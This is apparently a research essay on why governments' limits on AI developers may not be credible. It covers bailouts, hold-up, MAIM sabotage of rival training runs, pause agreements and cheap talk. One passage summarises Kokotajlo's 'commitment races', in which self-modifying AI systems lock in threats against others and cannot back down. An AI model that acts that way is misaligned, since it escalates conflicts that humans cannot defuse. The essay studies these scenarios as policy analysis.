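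By the autumn of 2026, some politicians wanted to rule out a rescue of AI companies before a crisis. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a draft resolution by progressive members of the House of Representatives that would have Congress refuse money and "exceptional regulatory support" to companies pushed towards insolvency by a crisis in the AI market. The sponsors had not introduced it by 28 October, and a resolution of this kind would not bind a later Congress. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* also urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. In Polychroniou's interview *Taxpayers Must Not Be on the Hook*, the economist Gerald Epstein says that a rational government would rescue neither AI companies nor their creditors, but he expects a distorted response.

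The draft resolution's mention of regulatory support matters because a government can help a company without giving it money. Waiving a limit needs no vote on spending and doesn't show up in the budget. An administration could keep its promise of no bailout and still let a struggling developer do what the administration had said it would forbid. So the promises of November 2025 are weak evidence that the administration would enforce a limit.

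Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’* (2026) reports that, a year later, President Trump pressured the board of the chip maker Nvidia into reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and strongly implied that Huang would not face prosecution. Huang had resigned in a scandal that raised questions about possible export violations. Nvidia's market value rose by nearly a trillion dollars in a day. Robert Reich, a former labor secretary, concluded that Nvidia was now officially too big to fail, and Horowitz, a conservative columnist, was similarly alarmed. But the episode is weak evidence about limits on AI developers, because Nvidia supplies them and would not be the main target of such limits. Concern for the economy also may not have been Trump's main motive, since Common Dreams reports that he is a close friend of Huang and has holdings in Nvidia.

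Lenders don't seem to be counting on a government rescue for every company. Horowitz cites a Reuters report that the price of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a cloud company that Nvidia backs, had reached 1,314 basis points, or about $13 a year for every $100 of debt. Nobody would pay that much if they were sure the government would rescue it. But CoreWeave is much smaller than Amazon or Google, and lenders may expect the largest companies to be treated differently.

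### When the announcer takes more than it said

Governments can also break their word by imposing new burdens after companies have invested. Kydland and Prescott suspected in 1977 that companies were not investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls. Some people at the time wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits. They argued correctly that the tax could not affect past decisions, but investors who saw it imposed would expect it to happen again.

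Economists call a one-off tax on existing wealth a capital levy. It tempts governments because the owner of a finished factory can't avoid the tax by not building the factory. Economists call a similar problem in private business hold-up, as when the publisher cuts its offer once the printing press is in place. Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for what happens between countries and foreign companies, especially in mining and oil. A country offers generous terms to attract the investment, but the company loses its bargaining power once it has sunk its money into the mine.

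The developer in the previous section had to spend 120 in total and could earn 200 without a limit. Suppose the government wants the project to go ahead on moderate terms and promises to cap its earnings at 130, which leaves the developer a profit of 10. Once the developer has built, it will carry on for anything above 50. The government could then lower the cap to just over 50 and collect almost 80 more without stopping the project, and the developer would lose nearly 70. If the developer sees more than a 12.5% chance of this, it won't build, even though the promised cap was meant to allow the project.

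A moderate limit therefore works as announced only if the developer believes the government will apply it and will not tighten it. Suppose the developer sees a 30% chance that the government waives the cap of 130, a 30% chance that it cuts the cap to 50, and a 40% chance that it leaves the cap unchanged. The developer expects 127, so it builds. But the announced figure has little effect on the decision, because announcing 120 instead of 130 would lower the developer's expected gain by only 4.

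Making the government stronger doesn't solve this. A government with the inspectors and courts to collect everything above 130 can also collect everything above 50, so a more convincing threat gives the developer more reason to worry that the government won't stop at 130. A ban avoids this problem because the government doesn't have to promise the developer anything.

Governments do have reasons not to seize investors' returns. Kydland and Prescott suggest that workers who control a government might choose a constitution that stops them from taking capitalists' wealth, because the extra saving would raise wages. AI developers also have some protection that a mine owner lacks, because they have to keep buying servers. A government that seized this year's returns would put next year's investment at risk. This protection would weaken if the government thought the building boom was ending anyway.

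### Rival states

A rival state has different reasons for acting, because it doesn't share in the project's output. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to disable any rival project that seeks dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying, then move on to secret sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems and, in the extreme, missile strikes. They write that a state seeking dominance "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion".

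They argue that the project threatens rival states' survival whether it succeeds or goes wrong. If the state keeps control of the AI, it could dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. A rival has no reason to spare the project just because its output is worth 30 to the state that built it. The same work describes something like the flood-plain problem at home, where switching AI off becomes more costly as the economy comes to depend on it. A rival would share that cost only if its own businesses relied on the other country's AI.

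A rival's reason to act may even grow as the project nears completion. Suppose the project's success would do the rival 100 units of harm, and an attack would do it 10, mainly through the risk of retaliation. The attack is worthwhile if it prevents more than 10 units of harm on average. The project becomes more likely to succeed as it advances, but an advanced project can also use its own AI to defend itself.

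| Stage of the project | Chance it would succeed | Chance an attack stops it | Harm avoided on average | Is the attack worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 80% | 4 | No |
| Well advanced | 40% | 60% | 24 | Yes |
| Nearly complete | 90% | 10% | 9 | No |

With these invented figures, the rival attacks when the project is well advanced. A state that foresees this has no reason to start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think that merely pursuing such a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act while they still can.

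The deterrent depends on rivals knowing how far the project has got, and thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that they would. They might not notice what was happening or understand what it meant. Superintelligence has no threshold as clear as a nuclear bomb's, so rivals could always tell themselves that it was too early to act. The state with the project also has to believe that rivals would act, and thezvi thinks one of the main ways the deterrent could fail is that the threat is real but nobody believes it.

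Thezvi also questions whether an attack would achieve much. It might delay the project by only a few months, though that might still be valuable to a rival that had almost caught up. Sabotage could also become harder as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors. Missile strikes on data centres would probably lead to full-scale war, which would make an attack far more harmful to the rival. If the attack in the table reduced the rival's payoff by 30 instead of 10, the rival would never launch it.

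The historical record supports thezvi's view. North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place.

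Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the doubt about whether a state would enforce its limit. They think missiles are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks can ruin a training run and leave few signs. They also want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. But sabotage that looks like a software fault is a poor warning, since the victim may not realise that anyone attacked it. A rival state lacks the economic reason to relent, but fear of war could stop it from enforcing the limit just as effectively.

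### Rules and discretion

Kydland and Prescott argue that governments should deal with time inconsistency by following rules. The economist Barro explains that before their article, the case for rules rested on doubts about whether policymakers were competent and well-meaning. There seemed to be no reason to restrict a good government. Kydland and Prescott supplied a reason by treating rules as a form of commitment, from which even a good government could gain.

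"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) recommends simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government breaks them, and suggests that changes to economic policy rules take effect only after two years. A similar delay for AI limits would keep a government from immediately waiving or tightening its limit once a data centre is built. The delay would not stop a legislature from changing the rule early, as the European Union did in 2026 when it postponed duties on high-risk AI systems.

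If the banned action turns out to be safe, applying a rigid ban would destroy 30 in output and prevent no harm. Suppose that automated research would do harm worth either 40 or nothing, and that the government finds out which only after the developer has built. Under a firm ban, the developer never builds, and the country neither gains nor loses. Under discretion, suppose it does build. If the research is safe, the government allows it and the country gains 5, which is the 30 in output minus the 25 in preparation. If the research is dangerous, the government bans it and the country loses the 25.

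If the research is as likely to be safe as not, discretion loses the country 10 on average, so the firm ban is better. Discretion is better only if the research is more than 83% likely to be safe. That threshold would fall to 67% if the machines could produce 15 in ordinary work after a ban. A government therefore has a better case for keeping discretion if it is fairly confident of safety or expects developers to reuse their equipment.

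Rules can also include exceptions. Buol and Vaughan's flood rule could cap relief at 10% of a property's value instead of forbidding it. Buol and Vaughan also describe how American bank supervisors once had almost complete discretion over closing weak banks, and could leave one open to avoid the cost of closing it. Since a 1991 law, they have had to take specified steps when a bank's capital falls below set thresholds.

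A similar rule for AI might lift a ban once a system had passed certain safety tests. Supervisors can calculate a bank's capital ratio from its accounts, but nobody has an equally accepted measure of whether automated research is safe. Somebody would have to judge the test results, and if they did so after the developer had built the system, they would face the same pressure to let the project go ahead.

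## Preparing early to escape or outlast a limit

A developer that understands why governments relent can prepare in ways that make them more likely to relent. It can build more than it needs, buy equipment that is useless for anything else, or finish before the limit takes effect. The money it spends makes the contested action possible and also changes what the government that announced the limit will later want to do.

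### Burning bridges

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s why it can help to have fewer options. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so an enemy that hoped to frighten it away now knows it will have to fight instead.

Dixit (1979), a working paper that became the 1980 article *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, applied this idea to a company that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. The company could threaten to flood the market if a competitor entered. But after entry, the company would normally do better to cut back and share the market, so nobody would believe the threat. Building capacity in advance makes the threat believable, because the company has already paid for the capacity and can produce more at little extra cost.

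Suppose a product's price is $120 minus the number of units on sale, and each unit costs $30 for capacity and $30 to produce. If two companies build and sell at the same time, each sells 20 units and earns $400, so a newcomer that has to pay $300 to enter will do so. Now suppose the established company has already built capacity for 30 units. It will use all of it even if the newcomer enters, because each unit now costs only the $30 for production. The newcomer could then earn at most $225, by selling 15 units. That is less than the $300 entry cost, so it stays out, and the established company sells its 30 units at $90 and earns $900.

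Extra capacity deters the newcomer only if the established company would use it after entry. In this example, anything beyond 40 units would stand idle, so it would not deter entry. Building a lot can also be the wrong response. Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* adds fixed costs that a company can avoid by closing down. The newcomer may then build so much that the established company leaves. To prevent this, the established company typically has to build less than it otherwise would.

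### Building too much to stop

A developer can use the same method on a government. Suppose a government announces a ban on automated research and expects such research to do $20 billion of harm, whatever the size of the project. As in the previous section, the government will apply the ban only if the harm is greater than what the country would lose by stopping a finished project. The developer can choose an ordinary project or an oversized one. For simplicity, the developer receives everything the project produces. All figures are in billions of dollars.

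| | Ordinary project | Oversized project |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation cost | 10 | 30 |
| Earnings if the government waives the ban, after the remaining cost | 20 | 35 |
| Earnings in other uses | 6 | 10 |
| What the country loses if the government applies the ban | 14 | 25 |
| Does the government apply the ban? | Yes | No |
| Developer's profit | −4 | 5 |

Without a ban, the developer would choose the ordinary project and make 10. The extra spending on the oversized project loses money by itself, because it costs 20 and brings in 15, but it makes the project too valuable to stop. After counting the harm, the country loses 15 from the oversized project, whereas it would have lost 10 from an ordinary one if the government had never announced a ban.

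Overbuilding in the hope of a waiver is risky for the developer. If the government applies the ban, the developer has spent 30 on something worth 10, so it has to be more than 80% sure of a waiver before it overbuilds. The plan also fails if the bigger project is more dangerous and the government would therefore stop it, as it would if the project did harm worth 30.

The developer also has a reason to avoid equipment it could easily reuse. If the oversized project were worth 20 in other uses instead of 10, the country would lose only 15 by stopping it, and the government would apply the ban. Klein and colleagues expected firms that fear a squeeze to do the opposite and prefer equipment with other uses. So a developer's choice of equipment might show whether it expects the government to relent or to take more than it announced.

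Anthropic's choices would both help and hurt it under a limit, because it can move its machines between uses but must pay for many of them even if they sit idle. The suspicion that OpenAI tied itself to the economy to force a rescue is hard to test, since a company that simply expected many customers would sign many of the same deals.

### Acting before the rules arrive

An expected limit can also make people act sooner. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, work out when a landowner will do this. Let p be the chance that the rules will reach the owner's land, B the value of developing it freely, and R its value under the rules. Acting early costs C, for example because the trees are not fully grown. The owner acts early if

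p(B − R) > C

The same condition applies to a developer that can escape a limit by finishing before it takes effect. If the developer sees a 30% chance of a cap that would cut its gain from 200 to 60, it will pay up to 42 extra to finish in time.

Lueck and Michael tested the idea on the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. American law forbids landowners from damaging the habitat of endangered species on their land. Protecting one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. Owners with no woodpeckers on their land could cut their trees freely, so those with colonies nearby had a reason to cut before the birds arrived.

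The study covers 1,199 privately owned plots in North Carolina, which the US Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Lueck and Michael counted the woodpecker colonies around each plot and allowed for the age, type and value of the trees. They estimate that owners had a 44.1% chance of felling a 50-year-old stand if there were no colonies within 15 miles. The chance rose to 50.9% with 171 colonies, the average in the area with the most birds. Owners in such areas also felled their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years earlier than those with only a few colonies nearby. Over the whole period, owners in the southern coastal plain felled an estimated 5,090 to 15,144 acres of mature pine to avoid the rules, enough to support 25 to 76 colonies.

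The threat therefore changed what happened to about one in 15 of these stands, even where woodpeckers were most common. The evidence is fairly good but not conclusive, because areas with many woodpeckers may differ in ways the study doesn't capture. The number of colonies within five miles also had no statistically significant effect. Lueck and Michael suggest this may be because some owners that close to the birds were already under restrictions and unable to cut any trees. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber.

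The law was already in force, and these owners feared that it would reach their land. A closer parallel to a newly announced limit is North Carolina regulators' 1999 proposal for stricter rules on draining wetlands. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount of wetland within a few months.

Gentler rules might lead to less early felling. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael 2004), a draft that followed their article, found little sign of it in the mid-1990s. By then regulators had roughly halved the acreage they required for each colony and had begun to promise owners who protected their existing birds that no further restrictions would follow. But the data for the 1990s came from 530 owners outside the timber industry, and *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael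 1998) had found that only industrial owners responded to the threat. The later result may therefore reflect who was in the sample rather than the gentler rules.

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn made a similar argument about fossil fuels, which he called the green paradox. If the owners of coal and oil expect climate policy to become stricter, they may sell more now, and emissions rise before the policy takes effect. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf looked for this effect in the American coal market between 1990, when Congress passed limits on acid rain, and 1995, when the limits began to apply. They found that coal prices fell, as Sinn's argument predicts, but found no evidence that power stations used more high-sulphur coal.

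Sinn's argument is strongest for fuel that is ready to sell. A company that would first have to drill a new well may decide not to, which is what Kydland and Prescott suspected of oil companies in the 1970s. A data centre is more like the new well, because it takes a long time to build and earns its money afterwards. An expected limit on automated research gives a developer a reason to build faster only if finishing early brings an exemption, a more lenient government or enough time to profit before the limit applies.

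The incentive to hurry is much clearer when the limit is on equipment. In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, but Nvidia could still sell a slower version called the A800. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter controls. Two months later the United States extended the controls to the A800. About $4 billion of the order was for delivery in 2024, which was too late to avoid the new controls. The companies also needed chips for the boom that followed ChatGPT, and would have bought many of them anyway.

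### When the limit leaves preparation free

A government may forbid an action but let developers keep preparing for it, so they can act faster if they later break the limit. Gan (2026) models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* with two rival countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable. Both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months.

In the model, one country starts six months behind the other. If it cheated on the first day while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the six-month lag because 81% of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If both countries keep the agreement for 24 months, the gap stays the same, but the follower would then need only 5.74 months to close it. Its computing power has grown sixteenfold by then,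 which makes its own research four times as fast. Ideas from the leader spread no faster than before, so the catch-up time falls by about half instead of three-quarters.

The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own work within that time. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, before the cost of inspections. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it goes undiscovered and 1 if the leader finds out in time. A 32% chance of discovery in time is therefore enough to deter cheating. As the catch-up time gets shorter, the countries have to pay for more intensive inspections to keep the chance that high. Without an agreement each would get 1, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspections.

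| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough inspection, per country | Is the agreement still worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

With these figures, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, it would last for most of the planned 36 months, and if they cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. Even while it lasts, inspections just good enough to deter cheating would fail to catch 68% of actual attempts in time.

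Gan's inputs are scenario assumptions, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The lag and the first catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of inspections. The fall in catch-up time depends less on these choices, because it occurs whenever the follower does some research of its own and its computing power keeps growing during the pause.

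But computing power might grow more slowly during a pause, because developers that can't use new machines for their most profitable research have less reason to buy them. Gan acknowledges that a pause could change investment. The follower may also gain little by catching up. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the pause ends on schedule. The follower overtakes the leader's paused AI, but the leader still reaches the model's final milestone first. Cheating would then be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself.

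### Commitment races

In the overbuilding example, the government and the developer each want to make their own choice irreversible before the other does. If the government binds itself first, the developer doesn't build. If the developer builds the oversized project first, the government gives way and the developer makes 5. But if the developer builds without knowing that the government has bound itself to apply the ban, the government has to stop a finished project. The developer and the country then each lose 20. The country would have lost only 15 if the government had been free to relent.

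*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for advanced AI systems that can rewrite their own code. It arises among agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, however unfair, because resisting would only make things worse. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do, so each agent wants to commit before it has had time to think. Two AI systems might each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but have slightly different ideas of what is fair, and then be unable to back down when they meet years later.

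Kokotajlo responds to three objections to his worry about commitment races, though he is not certain that these races are a big problem. The first objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the danger and choose better commitments. He replies that the pressure to be first makes them choose while they still know too little. The second is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, so there is no reason to expect AI systems to. He replies that people can't bind themselves by editing their own code, and that costly fights do happen where no authority prevents them. The third is that any agent foolish enough to rush into a commitment might be too foolish to do much damage. He hopes so but would not rely on it.

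Commitment races are probably a smaller problem between governments and companies. To be first in such a race, a side must make its commitment known before the other commits. Legislatures debate in public and large data centres are hard to hide, so neither side is likely to commit without knowing what the other has done. Developers can also bind themselves more firmly, because a legislature can repeal a law but a developer can't recover its sunk costs by changing its mind.

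## What a declaration without enforcement can do

Many limits on AI developers have less force than a law, even one that may later be repealed. For example, several governments might sign a joint statement with no inspector and no penalty. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that talk can still matter without enforcement. Speaking doesn't directly change anyone's payoff, but listeners respond to what they hear, and their responses do. The paper therefore considers it a confusion to dismiss all such talk, as some economists do and as a developer might on the grounds that the words bind nobody.

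### Two tests for a statement

In their simplest example, a company wants to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job if she is able and an easier one if she isn't. If Sally would be happiest in the job that matches her ability, she will tell the truth and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim to be able, so the company learns nothing from what she says.

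Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to statements about what someone will do. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. When a woman who wants to eat with a friend tells him "I'm going to the second restaurant", her statement passes both tests. Once he believes her, she expects to find him there and wants to go. If she were going somewhere else, she would have no reason to send him to the wrong place.

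A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma gives the other player no reason to expect cooperation. Suppose two colleagues each get 7 if both work hard on a project and 6 if both are lazy. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the lazy one gets 8. Each does better by being lazy whatever the other does, so neither would keep a promise to work hard. Each would also want the other to believe the promise whether or not it was sincere, so making it is not evidence of sincerity.

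The stag hunt is harder to judge. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts a stag, that hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A hunter who promises to hunt a stag, and is believed, will want to do so, because 9 is more than 8. But a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits would also like the partner to hunt a stag, because that leaves more rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the partner therefore learns nothing from the announcement, so it should not help them cooperate.

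Farrell and Rabin find this objection reasonable, but they suspect that talking would still help the hunters cooperate a good deal. They compare the hunters to two companies that each offer to cut output if the other does. Each company wants its competitor to believe the offer even if it plans to cheat, so by Aumann's reasoning such offers should be harmless. Yet competition law discourages them, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments generally support the law.

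### Announcers who need one another

Several governments or large customers may each be willing to keep to a limit as long as the others do. Suppose two large buyers announce that they will not buy from any developer that automates its research, and the developer would give up its plan if both refused. If the buyers' payoffs match the hunters', each gets 9 when both refuse and 7 when both buy. A buyer that refuses alone gets 0, because it goes without the best AI and the developer automates its research anyway. The other buyer gets 8, because it has that AI to itself.

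Aumann's objection applies here, since a buyer that intended to break its word would still want the other to refuse. Refusing is also risky, because it is the better choice only for a buyer that is more than 87.5% sure the other will refuse too. The buyers are unlikely to be that confident unless they have talked, and even talking may not make them confident enough.

The objection depends on what a buyer gains by cheating. Suppose buying alone is worth 6 instead of 8, perhaps because a developer with only one large customer has to charge it more. A buyer that intended to buy would then want the other to buy too, so it would have no reason to announce a refusal it didn't mean. The announcement now passes both tests, and each buyer needs to be only 70% sure that the other will refuse.

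Larger groups need much more trust. Suppose that ten governments have the original payoffs and the limit fails if even one of them drops out. Each must then be 87.5% sure that all nine others will keep to the limit. If their decisions are independent, each of the nine has to be 98.5% reliable. If each is only 95% reliable, the chance that all nine keep to it is 63%.

A limit that could survive one defection would look much safer, because the chance that at least eight of the nine others hold is 93%. But if the other nine were going to hold, any member could leave and the limit would still work. A member that gained anything by leaving would then have a reason to do so, and its promise to hold would no longer be self-committing.

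Governments may also want a common limit but disagree about what it should be. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied a similar problem among companies deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. Talking helped them coordinate, but never completely if their interests conflicted even slightly. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces a different plan, the announcements cancel out. They also cite an experiment with a somewhat similar game, in which people coordinated much better when only one of them could speak. Governments may therefore achieve more if one proposes a figure for the others to endorse than if each announces its own.

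### One announcer who would rather relent

In the opening example, the government got 10 if the company refrained, 5 if the company went ahead and the government waived the limit, and 2 if the company went ahead and the government applied it. The government's threat to apply the limit is not self-committing, because once the company has gone ahead, the government would rather have 5 than 2. The threat may seem to pass the first test, because if the company believes the threat, it will refrain and the government will never have to act. But that test, like Selten's, has to be applied as if the company had already gone ahead.

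The threat isn't self-signalling either, even when the government means it. A tougher government, with a payoff of 6 from applying the limit, would carry out its threat. But both kinds of government want the company to refrain, so both will make the same announcement. If the company put the chance of facing the tougher kind at 30% before the announcement, it has no reason to revise that estimate afterwards, however strongly the government words the limit.

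A government can still use talk to tell a company where the limit lies. If the government is determined to enforce the limit and the company wants to avoid a fight, both want the company to know which projects would cause one. But the government may exaggerate a little, perhaps announcing a ceiling of $5 billion when it would tolerate a gain of $6 billion. Farrell and Rabin describe a 1982 result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that covers such cases. The listener doubts exact claims because it expects exaggeration, but it can believe rough claims if the speaker could only exaggerate by more than it would want to. The more their interests conflict, the rougher the claims have to be. For example, a company might believe a government that said it would act against fully automated research but not against coding assistants, yet doubt any precise figure.

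### Agreements and promises in the laboratory

People keep unenforceable agreements more often than this theory predicts. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested agreements alone, fines alone, and both together. The figures below come from *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002), which takes them from a 1994 book by the same three researchers.

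Eight people received 10 or 25 tokens each in every round. They could invest the tokens for a fixed return or put them into a shared resource that, like a fishery, paid less to everyone when people overused it. The group earned most when it put 36 tokens into the resource. Selfish players would together put in 64 and earn 39% of the best possible result. In some versions the participants could meet and agree on a plan, but each then chose alone and anonymously, and the experimenters enforced nothing. In others, they could pay a fee to fine one another.

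| Rules, with 25 tokens each | Share of the best possible result | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| A discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| A discussion, then a vote in favour of fines | 93% | 90% |

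A single discussion worked better than fines alone. When people had only fines, they used them so often that they ended up worse off than with no rules at all. Participants broke their agreements 25% of the time after a single discussion, 13% when they could talk before every round, and 4% when they had voted for fines. The 4% figure probably overstates the effect of fines, since groups that voted for them may have been more cooperative to begin with. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how much fines add once people can talk.

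The discussions did more than help people work out the best plan. Ostrom reports an experiment by Moir in which the experimenter simply told participants which plan would earn the group most, and their behaviour changed only in the next round. People who talked could also agree on what each would do, come to trust one another, and scold the group when they saw from its total investment that somebody had cheated, though they couldn't see who.

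Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied promises from one person to another. Player A could stay out, in which case both players got $5, or could trust player B. If B behaved well, A had a five-in-six chance of $12 and a one-in-six chance of nothing. If B behaved selfishly, A got nothing. An early version, *Promises & Partnership*, explains that, because of the element of chance, an A who got nothing could not tell whether B had cheated or A had been unlucky.

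When B behaved well, A got $10 on average, so an A who cared only about the average had to believe the chance of this was above 50%. The supplement to *Promises and Partnership* lists other treatments in which both players got $7 if A stayed out, which raised that figure to 70%. B could sometimes send A a written message first. Charness and Dufwenberg found that promises made people more trustworthy, even though a selfish B would cheat whatever the message said. They attribute this to people wanting to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone they think is counting on them. Other researchers repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure, to check whether people had been worried about what the experimenters would think, and got statistically indistinguishable results.

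Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found that changes in what people expected could not explain the effect of promises, and concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues that talking before a one-off choice works more by activating social norms than by making people feel part of a group. These explanations differ on the motive, but in each, people care about something besides the money.

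The experiments are good evidence that words can change behavior without enforcement. They are weaker evidence about how a limit would fare with billions of dollars at stake, since participants in the shared-resource experiments earned $15 to $25 for an hour or so. Even at that scale, groups did worse when the temptation was greater. Those that talked repeatedly achieved 99% of the best possible result when each person had 10 tokens, but only 73% when each had 25.

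The participants were also equals who agreed on a limit for themselves, which makes them a fair model of governments that promise one another to hold a limit, or of developers that agree to hold back together, but a poor model of a government that tells a developer what to do. Guilt may not carry over to governments either, because the officials keeping a promise five years later may not be the ones who made it. The later officials may feel more obliged to the workers who would lose their jobs if the government applied the limit.

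### When others are watching

Officials who feel no guilt may still worry about what voters will think. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who make a public threat and then back down lose support at home, a loss known as an audience cost. In the opening example, if public anger over waiving the limit reduced the government's payoff by 4, waiving would be worth 1 instead of 5, and the government would prefer to apply the limit, which is worth 2. The announcement would no longer be cheap talk, even though no court could enforce it.

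In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz tested whether people disapprove of leaders who make empty threats. He asked Americans to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others read that he threatened to use force and then stayed out. People disapproved more of the president who had made the empty threat, although the invasion ended the same way. This is good evidence that people dislike empty threats, but the participants were judging a short story with few other details. Real voters would also consider the economy and the rest of the president's record.

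Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied real crises in a 2011 article and concluded that audience costs were usually small. Leaders avoided threats so clear that backing down would be hard, and the public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched earlier statements. Both points are a problem for limits on AI. A government can say that it "would not support" automated research without saying what it would do if the research went ahead. Voters who use the resulting products or work in the data centres may be glad when the government relents, and others may not notice.

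If nobody is monitoring compliance, a vague declaration may be the only kind a developer will believe, but violations of it are also the hardest to prove. A government that wants audience costs to hold it to its word has to name the forbidden action and the penalty, which leaves it less room to retreat if the limit turns out to be a mistake.

Reputation can have a similar effect, though a stronger one on a regulator that plans to set limits for many years than on a government that expects to leave office. Audiences may help make promises, as well as threats, believable. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment in which Takei reached this conclusion.

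### Four ways to pay for a statement

Several kinds of cost can back up a statement, and audience costs are one of them. Patell and Guest classify such costs using Kai Quek's 2021 scheme, which builds on Fearon's 1997 work. The scheme sorts costs by when the speaker incurs them and whether the speaker can avoid or recover them by keeping its word. The table adds a cost of 4 to the government's choice in the opening example.

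| Kind of cost | When the speaker pays | Example | Payoff from applying the limit | Payoff from waiving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | A private assurance | 2 | 5 |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public vow | 2 | 1 |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops | −2 | 1 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad | −2 | 1 |
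| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the money if it keeps its word | Bomb shelters, which reduce losses if a threatened war comes | 2 | 1 |

Tied hands and reducible costs change the government's later choice between enforcing the limit and waiving it. With a sunk or instalment cost, its payoff is 4 lower either way, so it still prefers to waive the limit. Sunk and instalment costs can make a threat more believable only by showing what kind of government is making it.

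For that to work, a government that means its threat has to be willing to spend more than one that doesn't. The tougher government in the example gets 10 if the company refrains and 6 if it has to apply the limit, so it gains 4 when the company believes it. The government that would relent gets 10 if the company refrains and 5 if it doesn't, so it gains 5. It would therefore match anything the tougher government was willing to spend. If preventing the action were worth 14 to the tougher government instead of 10, it would gain 8. It could then set itself apart by spending 6, which is more than the other government would gain.

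A sunk-cost signal is money that the announcer of a limit spends to show that it is serious. If the signal works, it strengthens the limit by making the developer more confident that the announcer will apply it. This is different from the developer's own sunk cost, which weakens a limit.

Many real measures combine several of these costs. Mobilising troops is expensive and makes a country better able to fight. A government that hires AI inspectors spends money at once and makes its limit easier to apply later. If the inspectors raised the government's payoff for applying the limit from 2 to 6, it would apply the limit even if the company had learned nothing from the hiring.

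### American promises of restraint

Patell and Guest examine an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten adversaries' survival. This promise would be especially hard to believe. If the United States developed AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work well before other countries did, it might gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in every area indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure that such an advantage is possible, but adversaries might fear it enough to attack before the AI was ready, which the promise is meant to prevent.

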